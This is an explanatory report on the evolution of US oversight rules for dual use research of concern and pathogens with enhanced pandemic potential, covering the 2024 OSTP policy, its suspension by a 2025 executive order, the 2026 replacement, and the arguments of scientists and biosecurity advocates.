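# The 2024 US Policy on Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential

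## What rules did the policy replace, and why were they rewritten?

The 2024 US policy on dual use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential sets rules for biological research that someone could misuse, or that could make a germ more likely to start a pandemic. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released it on May 6, 2024. It was due to take effect a year later, but an executive order of May 5, 2025 called for a replacement, which OSTP published in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for Congress, explained in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) that such policies do not have the force of law. Agencies write them into the terms of grants, and an institution that ignores them can lose its funding.

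Dual use research of concern, or DURC, is legitimate life sciences research whose results could, with little or no change, be used to cause serious harm. An experiment showing how a virus can defeat a vaccine would help vaccine designers but might also help an attacker. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is routine, and the policy debate concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

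A pathogen with pandemic potential (PPP) is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease or death. When an experiment produces such a pathogen by increasing its transmissibility or virulence (the harm it does to its host), or by weakening existing immunity, the 2024 policy calls the result a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). Earlier documents used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" (ePPP), and its narrower definition became one of the main complaints against the old rules.

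Oversight has to address both accidents and malice, which require different remedies. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set out the usual distinction between biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means the practices and equipment that protect laboratory workers, the community and the environment from infection. Biosecurity means protecting biological materials from theft, loss or misuse. Securing materials is not enough for DURC, because the danger may come from a published method.

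### The rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017

The idea of DURC goes back to a 2004 report by the National Research Council, which identified seven kinds of experiment for extra review: making a vaccine ineffective, conferring resistance to useful drugs, raising virulence, raising transmissibility, changing the range of hosts, evading detection, and turning an agent into a weapon. The White House set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, in 2005, and the board proposed an oversight system in 2007. Gerald Parker, who later chaired the board, told a House subcommittee that the government did not act on the proposal until 2012, and then only because of two influenza studies (Parker 2023, *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards*). He was giving his personal views, but the sequence of dates supports them.

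In those studies, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered highly pathogenic bird flu so that it could pass through the air between mammals. Security and arms control specialists feared that a hostile state or terrorist group would use the detailed methods. The scientists answered that the work was essential to public health and that existing biosafety guidelines were enough.

The federal DURC policy of 2012 required funding agencies to look for such research in their own portfolios. The institutional policy of 2014 required universities and other research institutions to do the same from September 24, 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023). Under both policies, a project needed review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and looked likely to produce one of seven experimental effects,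 which resembled the 2004 list. Researchers flagged the project, the institution assessed it and drew up a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency approved the plan. US institutions that received federal life sciences funding had to follow this process even for projects that someone else paid for.

Laboratory accidents prompted the next round of policy changes. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had inactivated. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of viable smallpox virus in a cold room. That fall, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, identified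 21 projects that contained such experiments.

NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function work needed further review. Its advice shaped the guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (the P3CO framework), which OSTP issued in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted its own version that December, and the funding pause ended.

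Under P3CO, an agency such as NIH had to refer a proposal for department-level review if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP. The pathogen had to be both likely highly transmissible and likely highly virulent. The reviewers applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. Their recommendation did not bind the agency. The framework did not cover pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, surveillance work, or vaccine development and production.

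GAO found that by September 2022, HHS had reviewed only three proposals under this process, all of them on influenza and all from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that had been subject to the funding pause; they were approved in 2018 and have since ended. The review group judged the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision removed the ePPP work. Having only three cases in almost five years might mean that such research is rare or that agencies were failing to refer it, and Parker noted that nobody knew how many projects should have been referred.

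### The faults

In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the HHS framework gave no standard for interpreting the phrase "reasonably anticipated." One expert told GAO that some readers would take it to mean that creating an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Officials at HHS and CDC agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance advising staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took that guidance as a sign that the criteria were not so clear, which seems fair. The department-level group could review only what an agency sent it, so vague criteria for referral weakened its review too.

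The auditors also objected to secrecy. HHS did not publish its reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria, and GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and that confidentiality allowed candid discussion. GAO accepted the concern but thought HHS could release non-sensitive information. GAO was still asking for more disclosure three years later, in *High Risk Research* (2026).

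NSABB's working groups found the PPP definition too narrow, according to NSABB (2023), the slides that presented the draft report. The definition required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so it could exclude a virus that spreads very easily but kills a modest share of the people it infects, even though such a virus could cause a catastrophe. Recommendation 2 in the board's final report was to count a pathogen as a PPP if it was likely to be at least moderately transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread, or at least moderately virulent, or both. The pathogen also had to be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, the capacity of health systems, or national security. Read literally, the "or" admits a virulent pathogen that hardly spreads, so the definition's limits depend mostly on the severe-threat condition, which is also a matter of judgment.

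The draft also made clear that the starting organism need not be a PPP, because what mattered was the pathogen an experiment might produce. By the same reasoning, recommendation 3 was to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, since a risky modification is as risky in a vaccine project as anywhere else. Mark Denison, a virologist on the board, had already noted the oddity that the exclusions covered vaccines and surveillance but not antiviral drugs. The board wanted to replace the exclusions with a fast federal review for urgent public health research.

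The board was less critical of the DURC policies. It found that they had achieved their original purpose but reached only a small fraction of the life sciences, and that a fixed list adapts poorly to new threats. Some institutions had chosen to review all their pathogen research, at a cost that varied with the size of their portfolios. Recommendation 10.1 would have dropped the list of 15 and required review of work with any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent if the work could reasonably be expected to produce one of the seven effects. The board advised only continued assessment of research done by computer.

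The board also wanted equivalent oversight for all relevant research that took place in the United States, whoever paid for it, or that had US government support. This recommendation, number 12 in the January draft, repeated advice from 2016. It was the hardest to carry out by policy alone, because the government cannot withdraw funding from a laboratory that receives none. The Congressional Research Service noted that it is difficult to know how much privately funded research wider rules would cover.

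Finally, NSABB asked for a single integrated system to replace the two overlapping ones. DURC review started with researchers and their institutions, while P3CO review started with the funding agency. The board wanted researchers and institutions to identify both kinds of work, with the most dangerous also going to federal review. Alex John London, an ethicist on the board, had reservations about giving institutions so much responsibility, because the consequences of this research are not only local. The merger was the last of 13 recommendations in the draft report and the first of 12 in the final version.

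### From the board's charge to the new policy

HHS had first asked NSABB to examine these policies in January 2020. The pandemic then disrupted the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. On February 28, 2022, NIH's acting director, Lawrence Tabak, gave the board a broader charge and asked it to review P3CO first and the DURC policies second, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022). NIH held public listening sessions in April and June, and the board presented preliminary findings in September.

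NSABB voted unanimously on January 27, 2023, to accept the report with modifications, though its *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record some concerns about the draft. Denison worried that the proposed scope might be too broad and that the draft conflated surveillance, vaccine discovery and gain-of-function research. Kenneth Bernard, a former White House biodefense adviser, wanted a period in which the government could change the rules if they did not work. NIH posted the final version on March 6, according to its *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023).

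Covid-19 was in the background throughout, but officials gave it a limited role in explaining the rewrite. OSTP officials told GAO that the policies were subject to periodic review anyway, and that this review was part of a wider review of biodefense that President Biden had ordered in January 2021. At the February 2022 meeting, Daniel Gastfriend of the National Security Council cited the pandemic as proof of how devastating a global biological event can be, a point that holds wherever the virus came from. None of these officials gave a laboratory origin as the reason for new rules.

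Press accounts gave the dispute over the coronavirus's origin more prominence. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* covered the board's vote alongside House Republicans' plans for hearings on the theory that the virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported both the vote and a warning from 150 virologists against needless burdens. Parker, who considered both a natural origin and a research accident plausible, said the controversy had "supercharged" the debate and argued that the gap in the rules needed to be closed whichever was true.

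Parker's account fits the record best. The dispute made the review urgent, but critics had reported most of P3CO's shortcomings before the pandemic. The PPP definition is a partial exception. Parker described its wider criteria as fitting viruses like SARS-CoV-2, and the board seems unlikely to have settled on "moderately" virulent without the experience of Covid-19.

Congress added its own mandate in December 2022, when the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, became law. The 2024 policy cites section 2315 of that act as a basis for consistent review of research proposed for federal funding that might create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens. It also cites the National Biodefense Strategy of October 2022.

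On September 1, 2023, OSTP asked for public comment on possible changes and allowed 45 days for replies. OSTP's *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023) cites advances in science and changing risks as the reasons for revision, and does not mention Covid-19. The notice's goals were to consider merging the policies, consider covering more pathogens and toxins, and strengthen oversight throughout a project's life. Rather than simply adopt the board's advice, OSTP asked whether DURC review could be limited to agents on certain federal lists, agents in the higher risk groups, or work that needed high-containment laboratories, instead of covering every pathogen. It also asked whether a pathogen should have to spread by the respiratory route to count as a PPP, and whether some exemption for vaccine work should remain.

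The notice also proposed a definition of "reasonably anticipated" in response to GAO. An outcome would meet it if someone with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." The expert would not need high confidence, and results that were technically possible but highly unlikely would not count.

Eight months later, OSTP released the final policy. When it took effect, it was to replace the two DURC policies, OSTP's P3CO guidance, and the HHS framework based on that guidance.

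## What did the policy require, and was it ever applied?

The 2024 policy set conditions on federal funding. Any university or company that applied for funds would certify that it followed the rules and renew that assurance every year. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), an agency could suspend, limit or end a project's funding and deny future funding to other life sciences research at the same institution. Colleagues could therefore lose future funding because of one investigator's lapse, which gave universities a strong reason to watch all their laboratories.

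The policy was weaker for research without federal funding. Agencies with the legal authority were supposed to require institutions that received federal money to oversee their privately funded research too. But NIH (2025), in instructions published that January, only "strongly encouraged" such oversight and did not ask institutions to attest to it. On this point, NIH's plan was looser than the 2014 rules. Laboratories with no federal funding were only encouraged to comply.

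### The two categories

A project fell under the policy if it met three tests, which concerned the agent, the expected outcome and the seriousness of the risk.

| Test | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A select agent or toxin, any Risk Group 4 pathogen, or most Risk Group 3 pathogens | A PPP, or any pathogen that the work could turn into one |
| Expected outcome | Any of nine, such as greater virulence or a changed host range | Any of four, concerning effects in people or work with extinct PPPs and known PEPPs |
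| Risk judgment | The research is DURC | The work could create, use or transfer a PEPP or an extinct PPP that may pose a significant threat |

Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession federal regulations already control. NIH guidelines sort human pathogens into Risk Groups by hazard, with Group 4 the most dangerous. The policy excluded a few Group 3 pathogens, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. It covered unranked pathogens if safety guidance recommended handling them at one of the two highest containment levels. OSTP therefore kept a list, against NSABB's advice, but made it much longer than the old list of 15.

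Seven of the nine Category 1 outcomes were changes to the pathogen or toxin itself: greater transmissibility, greater virulence, greater toxicity, greater stability or ease of dissemination, a changed range of hosts or tissues, evasion of standard tests, and resistance to drugs or vaccines. The other two were defeating existing immunity and making a host population more susceptible. For research to fall under Category 1, the institution or the agency also had to judge that it was DURC.

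For Category 2, the first three outcomes were greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in people. The fourth was generating, using, reconstituting or transferring an extinct PPP or a known PEPP. The extinct pathogens were the two forms of smallpox virus and the 1918 influenza virus. As NSABB had advised, the starting organism did not have to be a PPP. But OSTP's final definition required a PPP to be likely both to spread widely and to cause at least moderate disease, while the board had proposed requiring only one of the two. The final definition therefore excluded virulent pathogens that hardly spread. A project that met the tests for both categories went into Category 2.

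Both sets of tests relied on the phrase "reasonably anticipated." OSTP kept the definition it had proposed in 2023, under which an outcome qualified if relevant experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood." This largely addressed GAO's complaint, but the definition set no numerical threshold, so two committees could still disagree about whether an outcome with a chance of a few percent qualified.

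### From proposal to decision

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, first checked the plan against the agent and outcome tests and flagged any possible match in the application. The funding agency then put the proposal through its usual scientific merit review. It asked the institution for a fuller assessment only if it was considering funding the project, so that committees did not spend time on proposals with no chance of being funded.

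The institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members with expertise in biosafety and containment, made that assessment. An institution could use its existing biosafety committee or an outside one, and members with a stake in a project had to recuse themselves. The committee decided whether the work was Category 1, Category 2 or neither. The institution had 30 calendar days after the review to report the result to the agency. If the work fell into either category, the institution had 90 days from that finding to send a plan for reducing the risks. The investigator could appeal to the institution.

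The agency checked the classification and could disagree with it. It was supposed to finish its review within 90 days of receiving the plan and an assessment of risks and benefits, though only "to the extent practicable." The experiments in question might therefore wait about six months after the committee classified the project, or longer if the agency ran late, but the rest of the project could continue.

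For Category 1, the funding agency convened its own reviewers, and an official at the Senior Executive Service level (the upper ranks of the civil service) made the final decision. Category 2 work also went to a panel in the agency's parent department, which for NIH was HHS. Panel members had to come from offices that did not report directly to the head of the agency component that might fund the project. They applied seven criteria that OSTP had carried over from P3CO, including scientific merit and ethical justification.

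The department's panel only made a recommendation. The decision belonged to an Assistant Secretary or equivalent, or to a delegate no lower than Deputy Assistant Secretary. In both categories, however, the policy also allowed the official with statutory responsibility for awards to decide. NIH planned to leave the final funding decision to the institute or center paying for the research, even for the most dangerous projects, which HHS would have reviewed.

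After an award, investigators had to submit progress reports once a year for Category 1 research and twice a year for Category 2, and they had to stop work if unexpected results brought a project within either category. Institutions had to report violations within 30 days. Agencies would report annually to the White House and publish a joint summary of the Category 2 experiments they had funded. They would also disclose the kinds of expertise on the department panels but did not have to name the members, so the policy only partly addressed GAO's complaint about secrecy.

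In an emergency, a department's secretary could exempt all research on a given agent for 180 days and renew the exemption as needed. The secretary first had to find that the research was urgent, that normal oversight would hinder an effective response, and that the benefits exceeded the risks. NSABB had asked for a fast review of urgent work, but this waiver removed the policy's review.

### An avian influenza proposal

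Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of whether an avian influenza virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals, much the same question that Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams studied. Highly pathogenic avian influenza is a select agent, so the proposal meets the first test for Category 1. It meets the second because the expected outcomes include greater transmissibility and a changed host range. The third is a matter of judgment, but an account of how the virus gained this ability could plainly help someone who wanted to cause harm, so a committee would probably call the project DURC.

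Whether the project falls in Category 2 is harder to settle. Avian influenza viruses do not spread easily among people, so the starting virus is probably not a PPP, and the committee has to consider the virus the work might produce. Under the policy, a change of host range counted if it helped the virus to infect people and pass between them. Spread among other mammals does not prove that a virus can spread among people, but researchers study it largely because of what it implies for people. If relevant experts saw a non-trivial likelihood that the work would produce a virus that could spread widely and cause serious disease, the project would belong in Category 2.

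From there the proposal would go to the HHS panel. Its members would weigh how much the results could help pandemic preparedness against the harm an escape or misuse could cause. They would ask whether a less risky study could provide the same knowledge, and how the team planned to communicate its findings. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could contribute what they knew. The experiments could not begin until NIH had accepted that the benefits justified the risks and had approved the plan.

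Routine surveillance of the same virus would normally avoid all this. A team that samples poultry and wild birds, sequences what it finds and carries out basic characterization is not trying to make the virus more dangerous. The 2024 policy listed such work, along with vaccine research, as "not typically within scope" of Category 2. It also listed antiviral development, which Denison had been puzzled to find missing from P3CO's exclusions. The word "typically" turned P3CO's blanket exclusions into a presumption, so an unexpected result could still send a surveillance project to review.

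### The executive order and the missing year

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that institutions had already developed plans and procedures to comply with the policy. In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and gave OSTP 120 days to "revise or replace" the policy.

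The order introduced a new term, "dangerous gain-of-function research," for work that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, most of them similar to the nine in Category 1. The definition did not include a list of agents. Agencies were to end funding for such research in "countries of concern," such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Elsewhere, including in the United States, they were to suspend it at least until the new policy was ready.

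The order did not expressly cancel the 2024 policy or change its effective date, so what happened in the meantime depended on the agencies. On May 7, two days after the order, NIH issued an *Implementation Update* (2025) that withdrew its January instructions, treated the order as superseding them, and called the 2024 rules the "proposed" policy. NIH also stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. On June 18, in a second *Implementation Update* (2025), it began ending or suspending existing support and gave grantees until June 30 to search their projects for work that met the definition. The order allowed for exceptions, but NIH said it would not accept requests for them.

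The Department of Agriculture (USDA) took the same view. USDA's *Notice* told grantees that the order superseded the department's implementation of the 2024 policy and asked them to report possible dangerous gain-of-function projects by June 27. The National Science Foundation (NSF) seems never to have updated its general award rules. As of June 2026, the rules in NSF's *Chapter XI* still referred to the 2014 DURC policy and the 2017 HHS framework.

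Universities came to different conclusions about whether the policy was in force. The University of Illinois' *White House Issues Executive Order* described the 2024 policy as paused and the older DURC and P3CO rules as still in place. The University of Georgia's information sheet, *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, stated that the policy "entered effect" on May 6, 2025. According to a newsletter, *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*, the University of California advised its campuses to keep following its own version of the policy for any funding agency that had not rescinded the federal one.

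Agency notices show that the 2024 policy never operated at NIH or USDA. They are the better evidence because the policy depended on agencies to apply it. It is less certain whether the policy operated at agencies that issued no notice, and some campuses may have followed the new procedures anyway. Reason (2025) dated the suspension to January 2025, which cannot be right, because NIH was still telling grantees that month how to prepare for the policy to take effect in May.

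At NIH, a halt replaced the planned review. Under the 2024 policy, the avian influenza team could have made its case to the HHS panel. After June 2025, if NIH judged that the project met the order's definition, the team could get no money for it and had nobody to ask for an exception.

That was supposed to last until September 2, 2025, when the 120 days ran out. OSTP missed the deadline by more than ten months. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, and NIH announced it on July 28.

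### The 2026 replacement

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces review of the most dangerous work with a ban on funding it. The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society, whatever biological agent it uses. The policy calls work that only might produce such an outcome "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after an outside review. Purely computational work falls largely outside these rules, as it did with the 2024 requirements.

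The avian influenza proposal would probably fail at the first step. Its purpose is to find out whether the virus can acquire a new host range, and no panel could approve experiments that sought to produce that change. The team could redesign the study so that the change was only a possible outcome, then apply for review. But the boundary between projects that need review and those that no agency may fund is uncertain. The policy defines potential using the 2024 language about "non-trivial likelihood," but it does not define "substantial risk," the phrase that sets this boundary.

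Under the 2024 policy, a risk mitigation plan described how to do dangerous work safely, but it now has to show how the investigators will alter their experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

A single review body for the whole government replaces the separate department panels. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. It has 90 days to review a project, or 30 in expedited cases, and makes recommendations to the funding agency, which still makes the decision. It must name its members and publish an annual report, which is more than the 2024 policy required. It may also audit up to a quarter of investigators' statements that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. There could be many of these statements, since everyone who seeks federal life sciences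 funding must attest to the status of the proposed research.

The 2026 policy also has broader foreign restrictions. Under the 2024 policy, NIH had planned to refuse to fund Category 1 and Category 2 research in seven countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, or by listed people and institutions in other foreign countries. If another country's oversight is inadequate and the research could pose a threat, the agency must assess the risk before funding it.

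An institution that breaks the rules may immediately lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The 2024 policy included loss of future funding as a possible penalty but set no term. Award terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the law the government uses to recover money obtained by fraud. An investigator whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. The five-year penalty can apply to failing to recognize the problem as well as failing to report it.

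Privately funded research remains a gap in oversight, as it was in 2023. Institutions that take federal money must now report such work to their main funding agency every year, but the ban applies only to federal funds. The executive order had given OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal support. The 2026 policy assigns the question to an interagency working group and acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation.

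The new system was not ready when OSTP published the policy. Counting from July 20, agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to create the review body, and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions. The list of foreign entities of concern was also due on November 17. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, counted from the policy's release instead, which would move each deadline back by about a week. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end once the guidance and the review body were both in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused in early September, but that was before either deadline, so it doesn't show whether the agencies met them.

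The next deadline is January 16, 2027. By then, every institution that receives federal life sciences money must have a review committee, a designated contact for dangerous gain-of-function research, and annual training for its researchers, and agencies must have added the new penalties to their awards. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their own guidance, while another gives them 180. If the longer limit applies, projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 could remain on hold until January 2027 without anyone missing a deadline.

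## Who wanted stricter rules, who feared them, and what did each side get?

The public had two chances to influence the rewrite. The first came in the winter of 2022–23, while NSABB was finishing its report. NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity* (2023) contains 16 written comments, and NSABB's minutes summarize remarks by nine speakers at the January meeting. The second was OSTP's September 2023 request for information, which drew replies to docket EOP-2023-0001.

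People who comment on virology rules are mostly those whose work the rules would affect or who have long campaigned for them, so neither round was a representative survey of opinion. Of the 16 written comments, three came from groups that wanted tighter oversight, one came from a university safety officer with questions about cost, and 12 came from individual scientists, most of whom thought the draft too broad or too vague. Many of the scientists depended on the grants in question, while three of the bioethicists on the other side disclosed funding from Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term future.

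### The case for tighter rules

Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, and five co-authors wrote a letter that compared risky virus research with medical trials. US research ethics rules protect the people who take part in a study. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous usually has no participants, but if the virus escaped, it could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk. Peter Singer and Arthur Caplan were among the philosophers and ethicists who signed the letter.

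The signatories wanted binding law, without exceptions, for all such research done in the United States or with US funding. They argued that even if 90% of qualifying studies went through review, one unreviewed study could do too much damage. They also wanted members of the public on the review panels and suggested a temporary moratorium until the new system was ready. Citing a news report in Science, they said at least 11 studies had qualified since 2017, although only three had reached the HHS panel.

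Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote to the board with two Johns Hopkins colleagues, as well as Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and David Relman of Stanford. They named two cases that the P3CO process had missed: experiments on mpox virus, and a study that made a recombinant form of SARS-CoV-2. Some experts thought both met the definition of ePPP research. Inglesby and his cosigners thought the lack of any review showed that the guidelines were inadequate.

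The group was blunter in its reply to OSTP, *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023). It objected that OSTP's questions focused on the burden for scientists and might undervalue everyone else's safety. It wanted the rules to cover all funding sources, because a pandemic would be just as bad if a private foundation had paid for the experiment. It preferred a federal regulation modeled on the rules for human subjects. The weaker alternative was to copy the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which bind privately funded projects at any institution that has NIH support for recombinant DNA research.

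The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supported most of NSABB's recommendations but focused on federally funded work. Its *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) called for spot audits of institutions and an end to the blanket exclusions, partly because the number of high-containment laboratories was growing. Its one exception would have let researchers develop drugs and vaccines against the circulating pathogen without the extra review during a declared public health emergency.

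A group of Japanese and British researchers went further than any of these and proposed a moratorium, and possibly a ban, on experiments that create ePPPs. In the comments that NIH compiled, they said the experiments had produced little of value. They argued that computer models and gene analysis could show how viruses cross between species, and that developing the technologies behind the Covid-19 vaccines had not required enhanced pathogens.

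### The case against casting a wide net

Most of the virologists who wrote to the board accepted that some experiments needed special review, but they objected to the draft's wording. Under the draft, a change in any pathogen's range of hosts could trigger DURC review. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois explained that, taken literally, this would cover routine laboratory work. Laboratories often grow human viruses in cells from other species, and a virus that replicates in a new host usually adapts to it. Adapting a human virus to mice tends to make it more harmful to mice and milder in people, and scientists developed live attenuated vaccines through this kind of adaptation.

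John Purdy, a virologist, pointed out that drug developers have to test whether a pathogen can become resistant to a new treatment, and resistance was one of the seven effects. Richard Webby, of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, worried less about experiments that plainly needed review than about routine surveillance sampling, which a cautious university might halt because it was unsure of the rules. Seema Lakdawala of Emory University told the board that surveillance of H5N1 bird flu was already overstretched, according to NSABB's minutes.

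Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, disputed the claim that the research had little value. In 2015, a University of North Carolina team used gain-of-function methods to show that SARS-like bat coronaviruses might be able to infect people. Kamil thought the pandemic might never have happened if governments had acted on that warning. This is speculative, and by Kamil's own account governments did not act on it, so the example shows only that such experiments can identify a threat, not that they have protected anyone.

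The other main objection was the burden on institutions. COGR, an association of more than 200 research universities and affiliated institutions, told OSTP that reviewers could not assess an unlimited number of pathogens. In its *Response to Request for Information on Potential Changes to the Policies* (2023), COGR predicted that some institutions, especially smaller ones, would cut back or stop microbial research, and that universities would judge the same pathogen differently. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB, 2023) wanted a cost-benefit analysis first, including a count of how much federally funded research the existing rules covered.

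Nobody had such a count. David Gillum, the safety officer at Arizona State University, had asked NSABB in January how much the changes would cost each institution and how much work they would add. The meeting minutes record no figures in reply, although Rachel Levinson, a board member, called for a study of the impact.

Inglesby and colleagues answered the charge that more oversight would chill research by arguing that the experiments in question were a very small part of virology. They added that society already restricts research for lesser reasons, such as sparing animals pain, and that weak oversight could lead to an accident, after which politicians might impose much cruder restrictions. They conceded that the rules would cover more projects and cost more, and that past P3CO reviews had reportedly been slow. To address this, they proposed more money and staff so that reviewers could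 quickly clear harmless work.

The two sides were partly counting different things. Inglesby's group counted the experiments that would end up under enhanced review, which would probably be few, while Brooke and COGR counted all the projects that someone would have to check first. A laboratory that adapts flu viruses to mice would almost certainly get clearance but would still have to request it. How much that matters depends on how many projects need checking and how long each check takes, and neither side could quantify it.

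### Where the camps overlapped

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which has 36,000 members, praised the NSABB draft a week before the vote, although it might have been expected to side with the worried virologists. ASM (2023) said that the board had incorporated its recommendations and urged agencies to act on them swiftly. Inglesby's center was also divided. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and senior scholar there, told the board that the proposed scope was too broad and that predictions of transmissibility were too subjective to use as a standard.

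Several critics of the draft also supported parts of it. Randy Albrecht, of Mount Sinai School of Medicine, favored a single regulation that applied regardless of who funded the research. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of NSABB's original members, agreed in principle with covering all microorganisms and recalled that the board's 2007 proposal had not relied on a list either. He objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated" because he had seen colleagues on an ASM committee on responsible publication interpret it in different ways. ASBMB opposed review of every pathogen but considered the list of 15 too narrow because it left out coronaviruses.

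Almost everyone wanted clearer instructions. Inglesby's group asked for worked examples, COGR and ASBMB for decision trees, and the Institute for Progress for a questionnaire and a help line. OSTP met at least some of these requests when it published guidance with examples alongside the 2024 policy.

### What changed between the drafts

OSTP's final text falls between the board's report and the old rules on most of the disputed points.

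| Issue | NSABB report, March 2023 | Request for information, September 2023 | Final policy, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered by DURC review | Any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent | The board's version, or a narrower one using select agents, Risk Groups 3 and 4, or high-containment work | Select agents, Risk Group 4, most of Risk Group 3, and some unranked pathogens |
| PPP definition | At least moderately transmissible and able to spread uncontrollably, or at least moderately virulent, or both; also a severe threat | The board's version, with a question about limiting it to respiratory spread | Likely to spread widely and uncontrollably, and to cause moderate to severe disease or death |
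| Vaccine and surveillance work | End the blanket exclusions; fast review for urgent work | Asked whether some exemptions should remain | "Not typically within scope" of Category 2 |
| Privately funded work | Same oversight whatever the funding source | Covered at institutions with federal life sciences funding | Required at federally funded institutions only where an agency has the authority; otherwise encouraged |

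According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, the final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before, which many scientists feared would complicate research on low-risk pathogens such as cold viruses. OSTP had already suggested a shorter list when it requested comments on September 1, 2023, before COGR replied on October 13 and ASBMB on October 16, so the scientists' replies may not have brought about the change.

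The earlier comments to NSABB are a more plausible influence. In January, Brooke asked for rules limited to agents known to pose a pandemic risk, and eight months later OSTP asked whether a narrower list would work. This inference rests only on the order of events, and officials could have come up with the idea independently.

The October replies may still have helped OSTP choose among its options. COGR preferred to keep the list of 15. Failing that, it accepted select agents and Risk Groups 3 and 4, but rejected required containment level as a criterion, which it considered unclear. The final policy came close to this second choice, using containment level only for pathogens with no assigned risk group. COGR had also called the board's PPP definition inconsistent because it was hard to see how a "moderately" transmissible pathogen could spread uncontrollably, and OSTP dropped that wording.

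Inglesby and colleagues had opposed all three ways of limiting the list. They argued that the name of the starting organism was a poor guide to risk because engineering could turn it into something quite different. They lost that argument for Category 1 but largely won it for Category 2, which was probably the more important one to win because it covered the most dangerous work.

OSTP did not always make changes that groups from both camps supported. COGR wanted numbers in place of "non-trivial likelihood," and the Institute for Progress wanted quantitative thresholds and an NIH team of forecasters to estimate probabilities, but OSTP kept its own wording. The institute came closer to getting what it wanted on emergencies. It had proposed a waiver limited to work on treatments and vaccines, and the final policy included a waiver without that limit.

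### Reactions in 2024

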